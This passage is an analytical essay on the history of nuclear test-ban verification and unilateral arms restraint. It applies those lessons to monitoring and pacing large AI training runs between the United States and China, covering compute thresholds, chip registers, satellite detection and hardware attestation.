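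This consensus lasted less than five months. In January 1959, American negotiators presented new test data suggesting that the proposed network would work only down to about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the number was about zero. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that setting off a test in a huge underground cavity might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of 300. An American panel thought a factor of ten was more realistic. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a ban was spending money on ways to evade one.

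The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy, and the United States wanted enough inspections to deter cheating. The United States asked for about twenty inspections a year in 1960, between eight and ten after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and then, by Daley's account, seven. Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three. Richards and Zavales also give the figures seven and three for a separate disagreement in January 1963 over how many unmanned seismic stations the Soviet Union would accept.

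Neither figure, three inspections or seven, followed from the seismology. By 1962 the United States expected 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union above the size it cared about. Suppose there are 12, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. Three inspections would catch the test 25% of the time, and seven would catch it 58% of the time. If four of the 12 events were tests, the chance of catching at least one would be 75% with three inspections and 99% with seven. Three inspections were therefore a poor defence against a single test but a fairly good one against a series, and whether a single test mattered was a military and political question.

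The negotiators gave up on banning underground tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests everywhere else and didn't mention verification, because each side could monitor the other from outside its borders. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Agreeing on a number of inspections might not have prevented this, since President Kennedy probably lacked the Senate votes for a complete ban.

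The dispute transformed seismology. Before 1960 the American government spent about $0.7 million a year on it. A panel recommended about $18 million, which Congress provided. The money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations, which also helped geologists establish the theory of plate tectonics. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor Soviet tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network.

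### The Group of Scientific Experts

Experts kept meeting in Geneva from time to time. After a meeting in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system and that the work needed a permanent group with a mandate from governments. The Geneva disarmament conference created one, the Group of Scientific Experts, in July 1976.

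*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) is an account of the Group of Scientific Experts by an Italian seismologist who took part from the beginning. The group had to specify a global network of stations, the links between them, and the centres that would analyse their data. Its members came from both Cold War blocs, from neutral countries such as Sweden and Finland, and from India, Pakistan and Egypt. Its mandate was to find ways to detect and identify seismic events, which left governments to decide whether anyone had broken a treaty. This division of labour probably helped the group survive the deadlock of 1979 to 1987. It held its first global trial in 1984, while the Soviet Union was boycotting the nuclear arms talks.

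The group's design limited how much data anyone had to send. Each station would routinely report a short summary of every signal, including its arrival time and strength, and would supply the full recording only if someone asked about a particular event. In the late 1970s the summaries travelled by telex over the network that national weather services used.

| Global trial | What the group tested |
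|---|---|
| 1984 | Exchanging summaries, mostly over the weather network |
| 1991 | Exchanging full recordings as well, over high-speed links |
| 1995 to 2000 | A prototype of a single international data centre |

Up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the data in the first two trials. The data came mainly from natural earthquakes, so states could practise together without revealing anything about their weapons.

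When governments finally negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, completed in 1996, they used the group's seismic design and modelled three other networks on it. These detect radioactive material, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. A preparatory organisation in Vienna runs the monitoring system anyway, which detected all six nuclear tests North Korea carried out between 2006 and 2017.

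Monitoring has therefore begun before full verification is possible. States receive the data and draw their own conclusions. The treaty also includes agreed rules for on-site inspections, the issue that divided Kennedy and Khrushchev, but states cannot demand an inspection until the treaty is in force.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Scientists outside government moved much faster in 1986. The Soviet Union had suspended its nuclear tests in August 1985, and the United States had declined to join it. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the purpose was to show that verification was no obstacle to a moratorium or a ban. The Los Angeles Times'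 *The World* (1986) reported that by mid-July, seismologists from the University of California had installed about a dozen devices near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, creating the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site.

These first instruments stood on the surface. The permanent ones were to go into boreholes about 90 metres deep, where they could detect an explosion of a few tons at the test site. The legal limit for a test was 150,000 tons. NRDC expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year.

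This was an example of demonstrative verification, in which a state shows others that it has done what it announced, although no agreement obliges it to. The Soviet Union said it had stopped testing, and it let Americans monitor its usual test site from stations nearby. The demonstration was limited because the stations surrounded only that site, and the Soviet Union had another in the Arctic. The Soviet Union was also free to resume testing, and did so in February 1987. That June, NRDC and the Academy agreed to move the stations.

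The Reagan administration was less welcoming. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed station sites in Nevada only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the measuring technique it favoured. A Soviet team was due in the United States that November to help NRDC choose the sites, but visa restrictions kept the team from visiting them.

In September 1987, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions near Semipalatinsk (Cochran, *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban*, 1989). They knew the location and size of each explosion in advance, so they could check how sensitive the seismic stations were and study how chemical explosions differ from nuclear ones and from earthquakes.

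In *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) conclude that the project proved scientists could detect, locate and measure underground explosions, and that this freed the official negotiations from deadlock. Both are from the Moscow institute that took part, and their claim about the negotiations is probably too generous. In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, and NRDC says the project influenced several moderate members. But Congress dropped the measure two months later, and in 1987 the White House rejected a proposal to put twelve official American monitoring stations in the Soviet Union.

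The clearest successor to the NRDC project was a joint programme begun in April 1988 by a consortium of American universities, the US Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy, with about 20 stations planned on Soviet territory. Later that year the two governments carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. NRDC had already shown that Moscow would admit American instruments, but the NRDC project deserves only part of the credit for the official experiment, which was built around the technique the US administration preferred.

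### How officials used uncertainty

The technical argument of the 1980s was about verifying the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they were observing the treaty, though the US Senate had not approved it. Both countries could detect explosions of that size, but measuring their yield was difficult.

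American officials described their seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, point out that a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. It had the same chance of measuring more than 600, and a government planning to cheat could not choose the direction of the error.

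The estimates also had a systematic error that repeated measurements would not remove. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the rock under Kazakhstan does, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size. In 1977 a scientific panel recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990 the American government used those estimates to repeatedly accuse the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

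The Reagan administration proposed to replace seismology with CORRTEX, a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The explosion crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. Since the testing state has to help install it, CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues considered this an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX would delay a complete ban. When the American and Soviet governments tried it in Nevada that year, CORRTEX reportedly measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet seismic estimate was 140 kilotons.

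Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral, since Paine worked for NRDC and van der Vink for the university consortium that ran the later seismic stations. But the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, also found that well-calibrated seismology would be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

Nancy Gallagher argues in her history of the politics of nuclear verification, which Daley draws on, that instruments narrow the range of reasonable answers, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate and sometimes exploit real doubts. In 1962, for example, American scientists planned to spend a year and $3.2 million digging an underground cavity to muffle a 100-ton explosion. By 1965 they had exceeded that budget and had not started digging. In 1966 they did muffle a small nuclear explosion, in a cavity left by an earlier one. Opponents of a ban could therefore point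 out that the method worked, and supporters could point out how hard it was to use.

### Monitoring a large training run

Suppose the United States and China agreed to announce every training run above 10^26 operations. A large run might use 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100. If the chips work at 40% of capacity for 90 days, the total is

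100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

The run would cross the threshold on its 29th day. To check that nobody was secretly doing this, the two governments would need several kinds of evidence, some of which already exist.

Verification would begin with the developer declaring to its government how many chips it planned to use and for how long. The government would then pass this declaration on. Declarations have a precedent in the European Union's AI Act, which already imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures, and that none had an independent technical way to check them.

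Counting chips would limit how much a country could leave out. It helps that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and only three firms make the special memory they need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has also located the buildings that house about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips may be unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters like the one in the example. A register that followed each chip from the factory to a data centre is still a proposal, as is an international system to check a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. Ansari thinks both need engineering work but no new science.

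Satellites and electricity records can reveal large data centres without their owners' help. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates for clusters of different sizes, measured in H100s.

| Chips | Power | What is visible from above | How many similar sites exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment on an unusually small building | Roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres |
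| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, among millions of other buildings |

A program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones. The owners of these data centres were not trying to hide them. If an owner did try, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Power use alone shows only that chips are busy. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but only in cooperative data centres. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

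A monitor needs internal records to find out what the chips are doing. These could be kept in a tamper-evident log, which nobody can alter unnoticed. During training, the system would regularly save a copy of the model's weights and compute a short code from it. Each code would also depend on the one before, so changing an old entry would invalidate all the later ones. An inspector could then repeat a short stretch of the run on a trusted computer and check whether the results matched the log. This method is not yet ready for the largest runs, and Ansari classes it as needing research.

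A log also can't show work that the operator never recorded. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device at the edge of a cluster that would capture all traffic entering and leaving it, so that the operator could not choose what to log. The device is so far only a schematic design. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that the firm is building on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines taps on network cables with repeated calculations.

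In hardware attestation, the chip itself produces some of the evidence. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which uses the key to sign a statement about the software it is running. Nvidia's H100 can already do this for commercial customers who want to know that a cloud provider has not tampered with their work. Nvidia's newer chips extend the protection to groups of processors, but a frontier training run uses many thousands. Customers also normally assume that the chip's owner will not take it apart, but a government might. No existing chip can both reliably count its own operations and resist such an attack. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such a chip, and that it would take another four years to become widespread.

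The most intrusive step is managed access, in which inspectors enter a site under rules that protect its other secrets. The operator might cover some screens, escort the inspectors and let them examine a random sample of machines. Nuclear and chemical inspectors already work like this, and Ansari sees no technical obstacle to doing it in a data centre. But no government is known to have let a rival's inspectors into a frontier AI data centre, so the rules that would protect trade secrets there are untested.

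If none of this is convincing, the operator can turn the chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would require this wherever monitors could not determine what the chips were doing. Shutting chips down would be expensive as a general rule, but it suits demonstrative verification well. A government that had announced a pause at one data centre could immediately invite foreign engineers to install power meters there to confirm that the chips were off. As at Semipalatinsk, the engineers would learn nothing about other sites.

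### Ten sites and a moving threshold

A developer who wanted to avoid the 10^26 rule could divide the example run among ten data centres with 10,000 chips each. Each site would then perform 3.1 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the threshold. If the rule applied to each site separately, the developer would not have to declare anything, although the finished model would be about the same. The rule must therefore count all the work that goes into one model, across every site. A monitor would also need evidence that the ten sites were working together, such as records of the traffic between them.

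Splitting a run usually makes it slower, because the sites have to keep exchanging results, but it is getting easier. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger. Each of the ten sites would also use about 10 megawatts, roughly the smallest size that satellites can reliably find, while each of a hundred sites would look like a hospital.

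Better algorithms weaken the threshold even if everybody obeys it. Suppose new methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take 1.25 × 10^25. The example cluster could train it in less than four days, and no one would have to declare it. Developers can also improve a model without a large new run, for instance by training it on a stronger model's answers.

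Lowering the threshold is the obvious remedy, but it makes monitoring harder. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements that would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At 10^24, a site with 1,000 chips could break the rule in a month, and it would be nearly invisible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of the system to fail.

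Their analysis also gives a good reason to start before there is a treaty. If every new chip were registered when it left the factory, monitors would only have to search for the older ones. Each year without a register adds to the number of chips they may later have to find. The United States could ask its own chip designers for these records without waiting for China, though China would have little reason to trust a register that only the US government could read.

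### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better verification instruments may make an AI agreement harder to reach, because the same analysis that detects a forbidden run can also extract secrets from the evidence.

If the example cluster reports its total operations every day, the rival can check that the run was declared before it crossed the threshold on day 29. The rival also learns when the run began, how often the machines fail and roughly when the model will be finished. The developer would prefer to give a single yes-or-no answer at the end, which would hide the schedule but come too late to serve as a warning. Even that answer may reveal more when the rival's AI systems combine it with satellite images, job advertisements and data on chip shipments. The rival can also keep the data until it has better systems.

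The inspected side therefore assumes the worst and releases less. This leaves the monitoring side with more doubt, so it asks for more access. Domestic politics can make this worse. A senator who dislikes the agreement might ask whether monitors would notice a run split among a hundred sites. Perhaps they would not, and the senator could then demand inspections that the other country would never accept. In the transparency trade-off, better analysis reduces the access that a monitor needs, but it also reduces the access that the inspected side can safely give. If the second falls faster, the range of access that both sides could accept shrinks.

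Daley shows how this could happen, but not that it will. The history of seismology is more encouraging, because better instruments outside the Soviet Union reduced the need for inspections inside it. But a distant seismometer reveals little besides the explosion, whereas a training log records some of a company's most valuable work. The argument is therefore much stronger for logs and attestation than for satellites or chip counts.

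One of Daley's remedies is "filterability", the ability to separate evidence of compliance from everything else. Before using an instrument, a technical body would specify what else the instrument might reveal. It would also test how much a rival could learn by asking repeatedly or by combining the answers with other data, and limit how long anyone could store the answers. The inspected side could check what the monitors had collected. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six small verification tasks, but not against a government's intelligence service. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable.

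Another remedy is to test doubts about verification before they are used politically. Experts would agree in advance on what a cheater could do, disclose who was paying them, let others repeat the tests, and publish the margin of error. A trusted panel could handle the parts that might help an evader. In the 1980s, a joint statement of what "a factor of two" meant would have made the Defense Department's claim harder to sustain, though it would not have stopped officials who opposed a test ban for other reasons.

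Daley also wants the sides to test methods together before their negotiating positions harden, and cites the Group of Scientific Experts as evidence that this can work. That group took two decades, but the physics of underground explosions didn't change in that time. An AI group would have to work in short cycles and revise its methods as chips and training change. Any agreement would also need a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity during a training run, with penalties that start small, such as extra inspections.

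### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Many of the people who build frontier AI now want tools of this kind. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

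The signatories worried that automated AI research, in which models do more and more of the work of building their successors, might improve capabilities faster than anyone could understand or control. They also thought that no company or country would want to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. In the text Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), they asked for the ability to slow down but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

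A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused its own training because of the incident, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further than the letter, calling on the companies to set up a pacing framework among themselves immediately, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

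The letter did not say exactly what "pacing" would involve. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes it to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a certain capability. IFP, a think tank in Washington, suggested in August that companies could move chips and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work and useful applications. The evidence needed to verify pacing depends on which version is meant. A power meter can confirm a complete shutdown, but to confirm that a company is serving customers instead of training a new model, a monitor must know what the chips are doing. IFP warns that without better verification technology, pacing could in practice mean pausing.

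IFP optimistically estimates that barely 50 people worldwide are working on verification methods. Besides Amodo's pilot, a start-up called Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. These descriptions come from the builders, but letting an outside team publish failures is a good sign.

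IFP recommends a much larger effort. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would lead a consortium of companies and charitable funders. The consortium would provide hardware for experiments, offer prizes for catching simulated cheating and build a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. IFP also wants a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which ran the seismic research that followed the 1958 Geneva meeting. Getting hardware is a major obstacle because one rack of advanced chips can cost more than $3 million, and a good experimental cluster might cost tens of millions. The first year of NRDC's project would cost about $7 million in today's money, so a private group could still pay for a small experiment.

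That experiment could be modeled on the chemical explosions of 1987. American and Chinese engineers could train a harmless model of known size on a single rack in a third country, using chips that both sides can already buy. Each team would attach its own meters and network taps, estimate how many operations the run used, and compare its estimate with the true figure. They could repeat the run with one team trying to hide part of the computation. Afterwards, each team would give the other all its recordings, and the other would try to work out what else they revealed about the model.

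## One-sided restraint and how rivals respond to it

Scientists can work out how to verify restraint before anyone commits to it, but someone eventually has to hold back first. When relations are poor, that party usually can't be sure a rival will follow.

How much a government or company risks by restraining itself depends on the kind of step it takes. A declaration states what it will or will not do, and breaking it damages little except reputation. An AI company could declare, for example, that it will never train a model to design viruses. A reversible pause stops an activity that could start again within weeks or months, as when a company pauses a training run and keeps the half-finished model. An irreversible act gives up something that would take years to replace, such as a stockpile and the factory that made it. Irreversible restraint is harder to find in AI, because a company that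 deletes a model still knows how to train another. Dismantling its data centres would probably come closest.

A unilateral declaration can have legal force. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France's public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific could bind it, as Kartchner and Pitman recount in *Alternative Approaches to Arms Control in a Changing World* (2002). France had signed no agreement and received nothing in return. A government that announces restraint on AI but wants to stay free to change its mind should therefore say so in the announcement.

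### Three strategies for drawing a rival in

Bunn and Holloway compare three ways of using one-sided restraint to get a rival to hold back too. Their example is a government that plans to take warheads off its missiles under a treaty that is not yet in force.

The psychologist Charles Osgood devised graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT, around 1960 to change how enemies see each other. Under this strategy, a government might remove 50 warheads, announce that it will remove more, and invite its rival to take similar steps. It would then continue for a while even if the rival did nothing, because a suspicious rival can dismiss one friendly gesture as a trick more easily than a long series of them.

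In tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory, a government might remove 50 warheads where satellites can see it, tell the press, and ask for nothing in return. The government removes more only if its rival takes an equivalent step, and it answers any hostile act in kind.

With conditional reciprocity, the government offers to remove 100 warheads if the rival removes 100 of its own or does something equivalent, and it specifies what would count as equivalent.

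| | GRIT | Tit-for-tat | Conditional reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves first? | The initiator | The initiator | The initiator makes the offer, but holds back only if the rival does |
| Do more steps follow without a reply? | Yes, for a while | No | No |
| Who chooses the response? | The rival | The rival | The initiator |
| Main purpose | To reduce hostility | To teach both sides to cooperate | To reach a particular agreement |

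Most of the successes that Bunn and Holloway found were conditional. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, the United States agreed to withdraw its missiles from Turkey once the Soviet Union had removed its own from Cuba, provided that Moscow kept the deal secret. A condition protects a leader from critics at home and reduces uncertainty about what the rival will do. But the count probably overstates how often this strategy works, because historians will find the successes more easily than the failures. When a rival refuses a conditional offer, the side that made it loses nothing and the offer may leave no public trace.

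Tit-for-tat protected reconnaissance satellites. American officials said publicly that they had no intention of destroying Soviet satellites, and each side left the other's alone until treaties confirmed the practice. This was easier because both could readily tell whether their own satellites still worked. Tit-for-tat is fragile when restraint is hard to see. If one side wrongly believes that the other has cheated, it retaliates, the other retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating until another mistake breaks the pattern. Two rivals who follow the strategy strictly and sometimes misread each other will each hold back only about half the time in the long run, however rare their mistakes.

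GRIT produced the largest result. On 7 December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 within two years and withdraw 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. He set no conditions. NATO later gave up a planned nuclear missile and offered limits on combat aircraft, which it had previously refused to discuss. Soviet generals complained that this was too little, and many of the conservatives who agreed with them supported the coup against Gorbachev in August 1991.

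Nikita Khrushchev had tried something similar and failed. Between 1953 and 1961 he cut Soviet forces by more than two million troops, but he also boasted about his missiles and supported "wars of national liberation". The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda. Rivals judge a friendly step alongside everything else the initiator is doing.

### Two pauses in nuclear testing

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in March 1958, reserving the right to resume if the other nuclear powers did not stop too. The United States and Britain tested through the summer, and the Soviet Union resumed in the autumn. By early November all three had stopped. President Eisenhower made the American pause conditional on the Soviet Union not testing.

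The moratorium lasted nearly three years, but diplomats failed to agree on a permanent ban, largely because they disagreed about inspections. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and cited French tests as its justification. Its new series included the largest nuclear explosion in history, which must have taken months to prepare. President Kennedy resumed American tests two weeks later. Each side could detect most of the other's explosions but could not see preparations to resume testing.

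American officials still remembered this in 1985, when Gorbachev suspended Soviet tests and asked the United States to do the same. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a UNIDIR study of unilateral initiatives (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), quotes Jack Matlock, later ambassador in Moscow, as saying that they were determined "never to be taken in again". President Reagan also thought that the Soviet Union had just finished its tests and had nothing to lose. The United States was modernising its nuclear forces and developing missile defences in space, so a pause would have set it back more.

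The way Gorbachev announced the pause made the suspicion worse. He wrote to Reagan on 28 July and told the world the next day, which Matlock describes as normal Soviet practice when Moscow expected no agreement. The White House hurriedly proposed a Soviet visit to the Nevada test site and publicised the offer just before Gorbachev spoke. Moscow dismissed this as a distraction. Each government had given the other reason to think it mainly wanted publicity.

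The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing for about 19 months, during which the United States conducted more than 20 tests. Suspicions about Soviet motives were partly justified, since a Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit described how test limits could constrain American space weapons, although a cynical moratorium could have been much shorter. Bidgood and Revill credit the moratorium with helping to revive discussions of testing, which led to joint measurements in 1988 and the approval of two older test treaties in 1990.

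A later pause got the response Gorbachev had wanted. In October 1991 he announced a one-year moratorium, and a year later the US Congress restricted American testing by law. According to Bunn and Holloway, the law required all American tests to end by 30 September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. Bidgood and Revill write that the American moratorium has continued ever since.

### Giving up biological weapons

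On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced all biological weapons and limited American work on them to defensive measures such as vaccines. He also ordered plans for destroying the existing stocks. He doesn't appear to have discussed the decision with Moscow first or asked for anything in return, so the decision doesn't fit any of the three strategies well.

The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. Nixon's science advisers had concluded that the weapons were slow, unpredictable and unreliable in the field, and deteriorated in storage. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it kept its chemical weapons. The government also needed to answer growing criticism of its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. However, American field trials had made military planners more confident that biological weapons could work, so the United States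 was not simply abandoning a failed technology.

The public Soviet response was encouraging. Moscow had insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. In August 1970, American diplomats noticed signs that this position was softening, and on 5 August 1971 the two governments presented identical drafts of a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but does not provide for inspections. Washington and Moscow had weakened an earlier British draft, apparently because they cared more about the nuclear talks they were holding at the same time.

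The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Scientists who defected from 1989 onwards described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

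The United States had tried to show that its renunciation was real by destroying its stocks, converting the facilities and letting the Soviet health minister visit one of them. But Sergei Rogov, a Russian expert on the United States, later said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the evidence. A separate American deception may have deepened this distrust. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence fed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme.

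People sometimes cite the case as a success, because a treaty followed, and sometimes as a warning, because the Soviet Union broke it. Both readings are fair. The American decision would have been sensible even if Nixon had known that the Soviet Union would cheat, because biological weapons added little to American security and the nuclear deterrent didn't depend on Soviet honesty.

### The withdrawals of 1991

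On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its short-range nuclear weapons on land and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took strategic bombers off alert and cancelled several missile programmes. Bush said he would do this whatever the Soviet Union did, but listed steps he hoped Gorbachev would take. Eight days later, Gorbachev announced a similar list and added ideas of his own. The two leaders' measures are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. Bunn and Holloway report that the United States planned to dismantle more than 3,000 warheads, and that observers expected the Soviet Union to withdraw more than 10,000.

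The timing explains much of this success. The failed coup a month earlier had made Bush worry about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons, some of which were in republics that might soon become independent. He also wanted to cut a budget deficit of about $200 billion. Neither country was giving up much that it still wanted. Parts of the US Navy already wanted to take nuclear missiles off surface ships, and the national security adviser privately called one of the cancelled weapons "a terrible program". A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's response would save about 11 billion roubles.

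Bush also prepared his rival better than Gorbachev had in 1985. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev on the plan that day, and Bush then telephoned him before speaking on television. Several senior Soviet officials still doubted that the offer was genuine.

Bush could have reversed the first withdrawals by sending the weapons back, but this became harder as the two countries dismantled warheads. The presidents never agreed on inspections, and no treaty has limited these weapons. Kartchner and Pitman note that the United States kept some aircraft bombs in Europe, and that Russia withdrew its tactical weapons from Central Europe but not from its own European territory. American officials later accused Russia of not fulfilling some of its promises, and the two sides have no agreed way to settle the dispute.

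No legislature voted on the withdrawals, as Bunn and Rhinelander (1997) point out in *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control*. This made them fast, but according to Kartchner and Pitman, Congress changed the law in 1993 to prevent presidents from making militarily significant cuts without a treaty or new legislation. A president who wanted to give up a class of AI weapons might face the same obstacle.

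### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

In April 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from Earth and hit their target directly. A Russian test five months earlier had left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris in orbit. That December, 155 states voted for a UN resolution supporting the American position, and more than 35 states have now made the same pledge.

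Sarah Erickson, in a contribution to Bidgood and Revill's study, reports that 54 companies in 17 countries have also endorsed the pledge, and that Italy proposed in 2025 to consider making it legally binding. But its effect is smaller than this support suggests. Only four countries have destroyed a satellite in this way, and the United States is the only one of them to have made the pledge. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained.

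Like the 1985 moratorium, the pledge came from a country that gave up little by making it. The United States had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and it has more satellites to lose to debris than anyone else. The pledge also allows it to keep building and holding missiles that could destroy satellites. Tong Zhao, another contributor to the study, thinks the idea's American origin was itself an obstacle in Moscow and Beijing, and suggests letting countries outside the main rivalry propose such measures. This would be easy to try with AI. Brazil or Singapore could propose that nobody connect an AI system to nuclear launch controls, and neither superpower would have to accept the other's idea.

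An earlier Soviet pause on anti-satellite tests had a more useful result. Yuri Andropov announced it in 1983, when relations with the United States were terrible, and the Reagan administration carried out its own test in 1985. The following year, Congress cut off funds for tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union held back. A country that pauses first can therefore get a response from its rival's legislature even when the rival's leader refuses.

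### When rivals reciprocate

Bidgood and Revill conclude from the cases of 1969, 1985 and 1991 that rivals seem more likely to respond when both sides have finished a round of modernisation, when they already trust each other somewhat, and when the initiator explains the step privately before announcing it. A step also seems more convincing if it requires sacrifice and is hard to reverse. Pressure to save money seems to help too.

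Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, as the study acknowledges. All three involve the United States and the Soviet Union, and most of the conditions changed together between 1985 and 1991. Bush had a better relationship with his rival, made a bigger offer and gave better notice, so any of these might explain why he got a better response.

The need for trust is a problem, because unilateral measures are supposed to help when trust is missing. Some evidence suggests that they can last without it. Rabia Akhtar, also writing in the study, points out that India and Pakistan have each refrained from nuclear tests since 1998, through repeated crises and without a treaty requiring it. Such restraint may never lead to an agreement, but it removes one source of danger.

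The condition about modernisation makes rivals unlikely to match restraint on the most capable AI models at the moment, if the three cases are any guide. Governments and companies are still racing to build more capable models and larger data centres, much as the United States was building new missiles in 1985.

A pause can also be hard to interpret when the side that pauses is behind. In 2019 Russia promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles anywhere unless American ones appeared there first, and ended the promise in August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich argues in the same study that the promise slowed the missile race in Europe somewhat, but acknowledges that critics could say Russia had simply been unable to build the missiles. A Chinese company that announced a pause while it was short of chips would face the same doubt.

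### Human control of weapons

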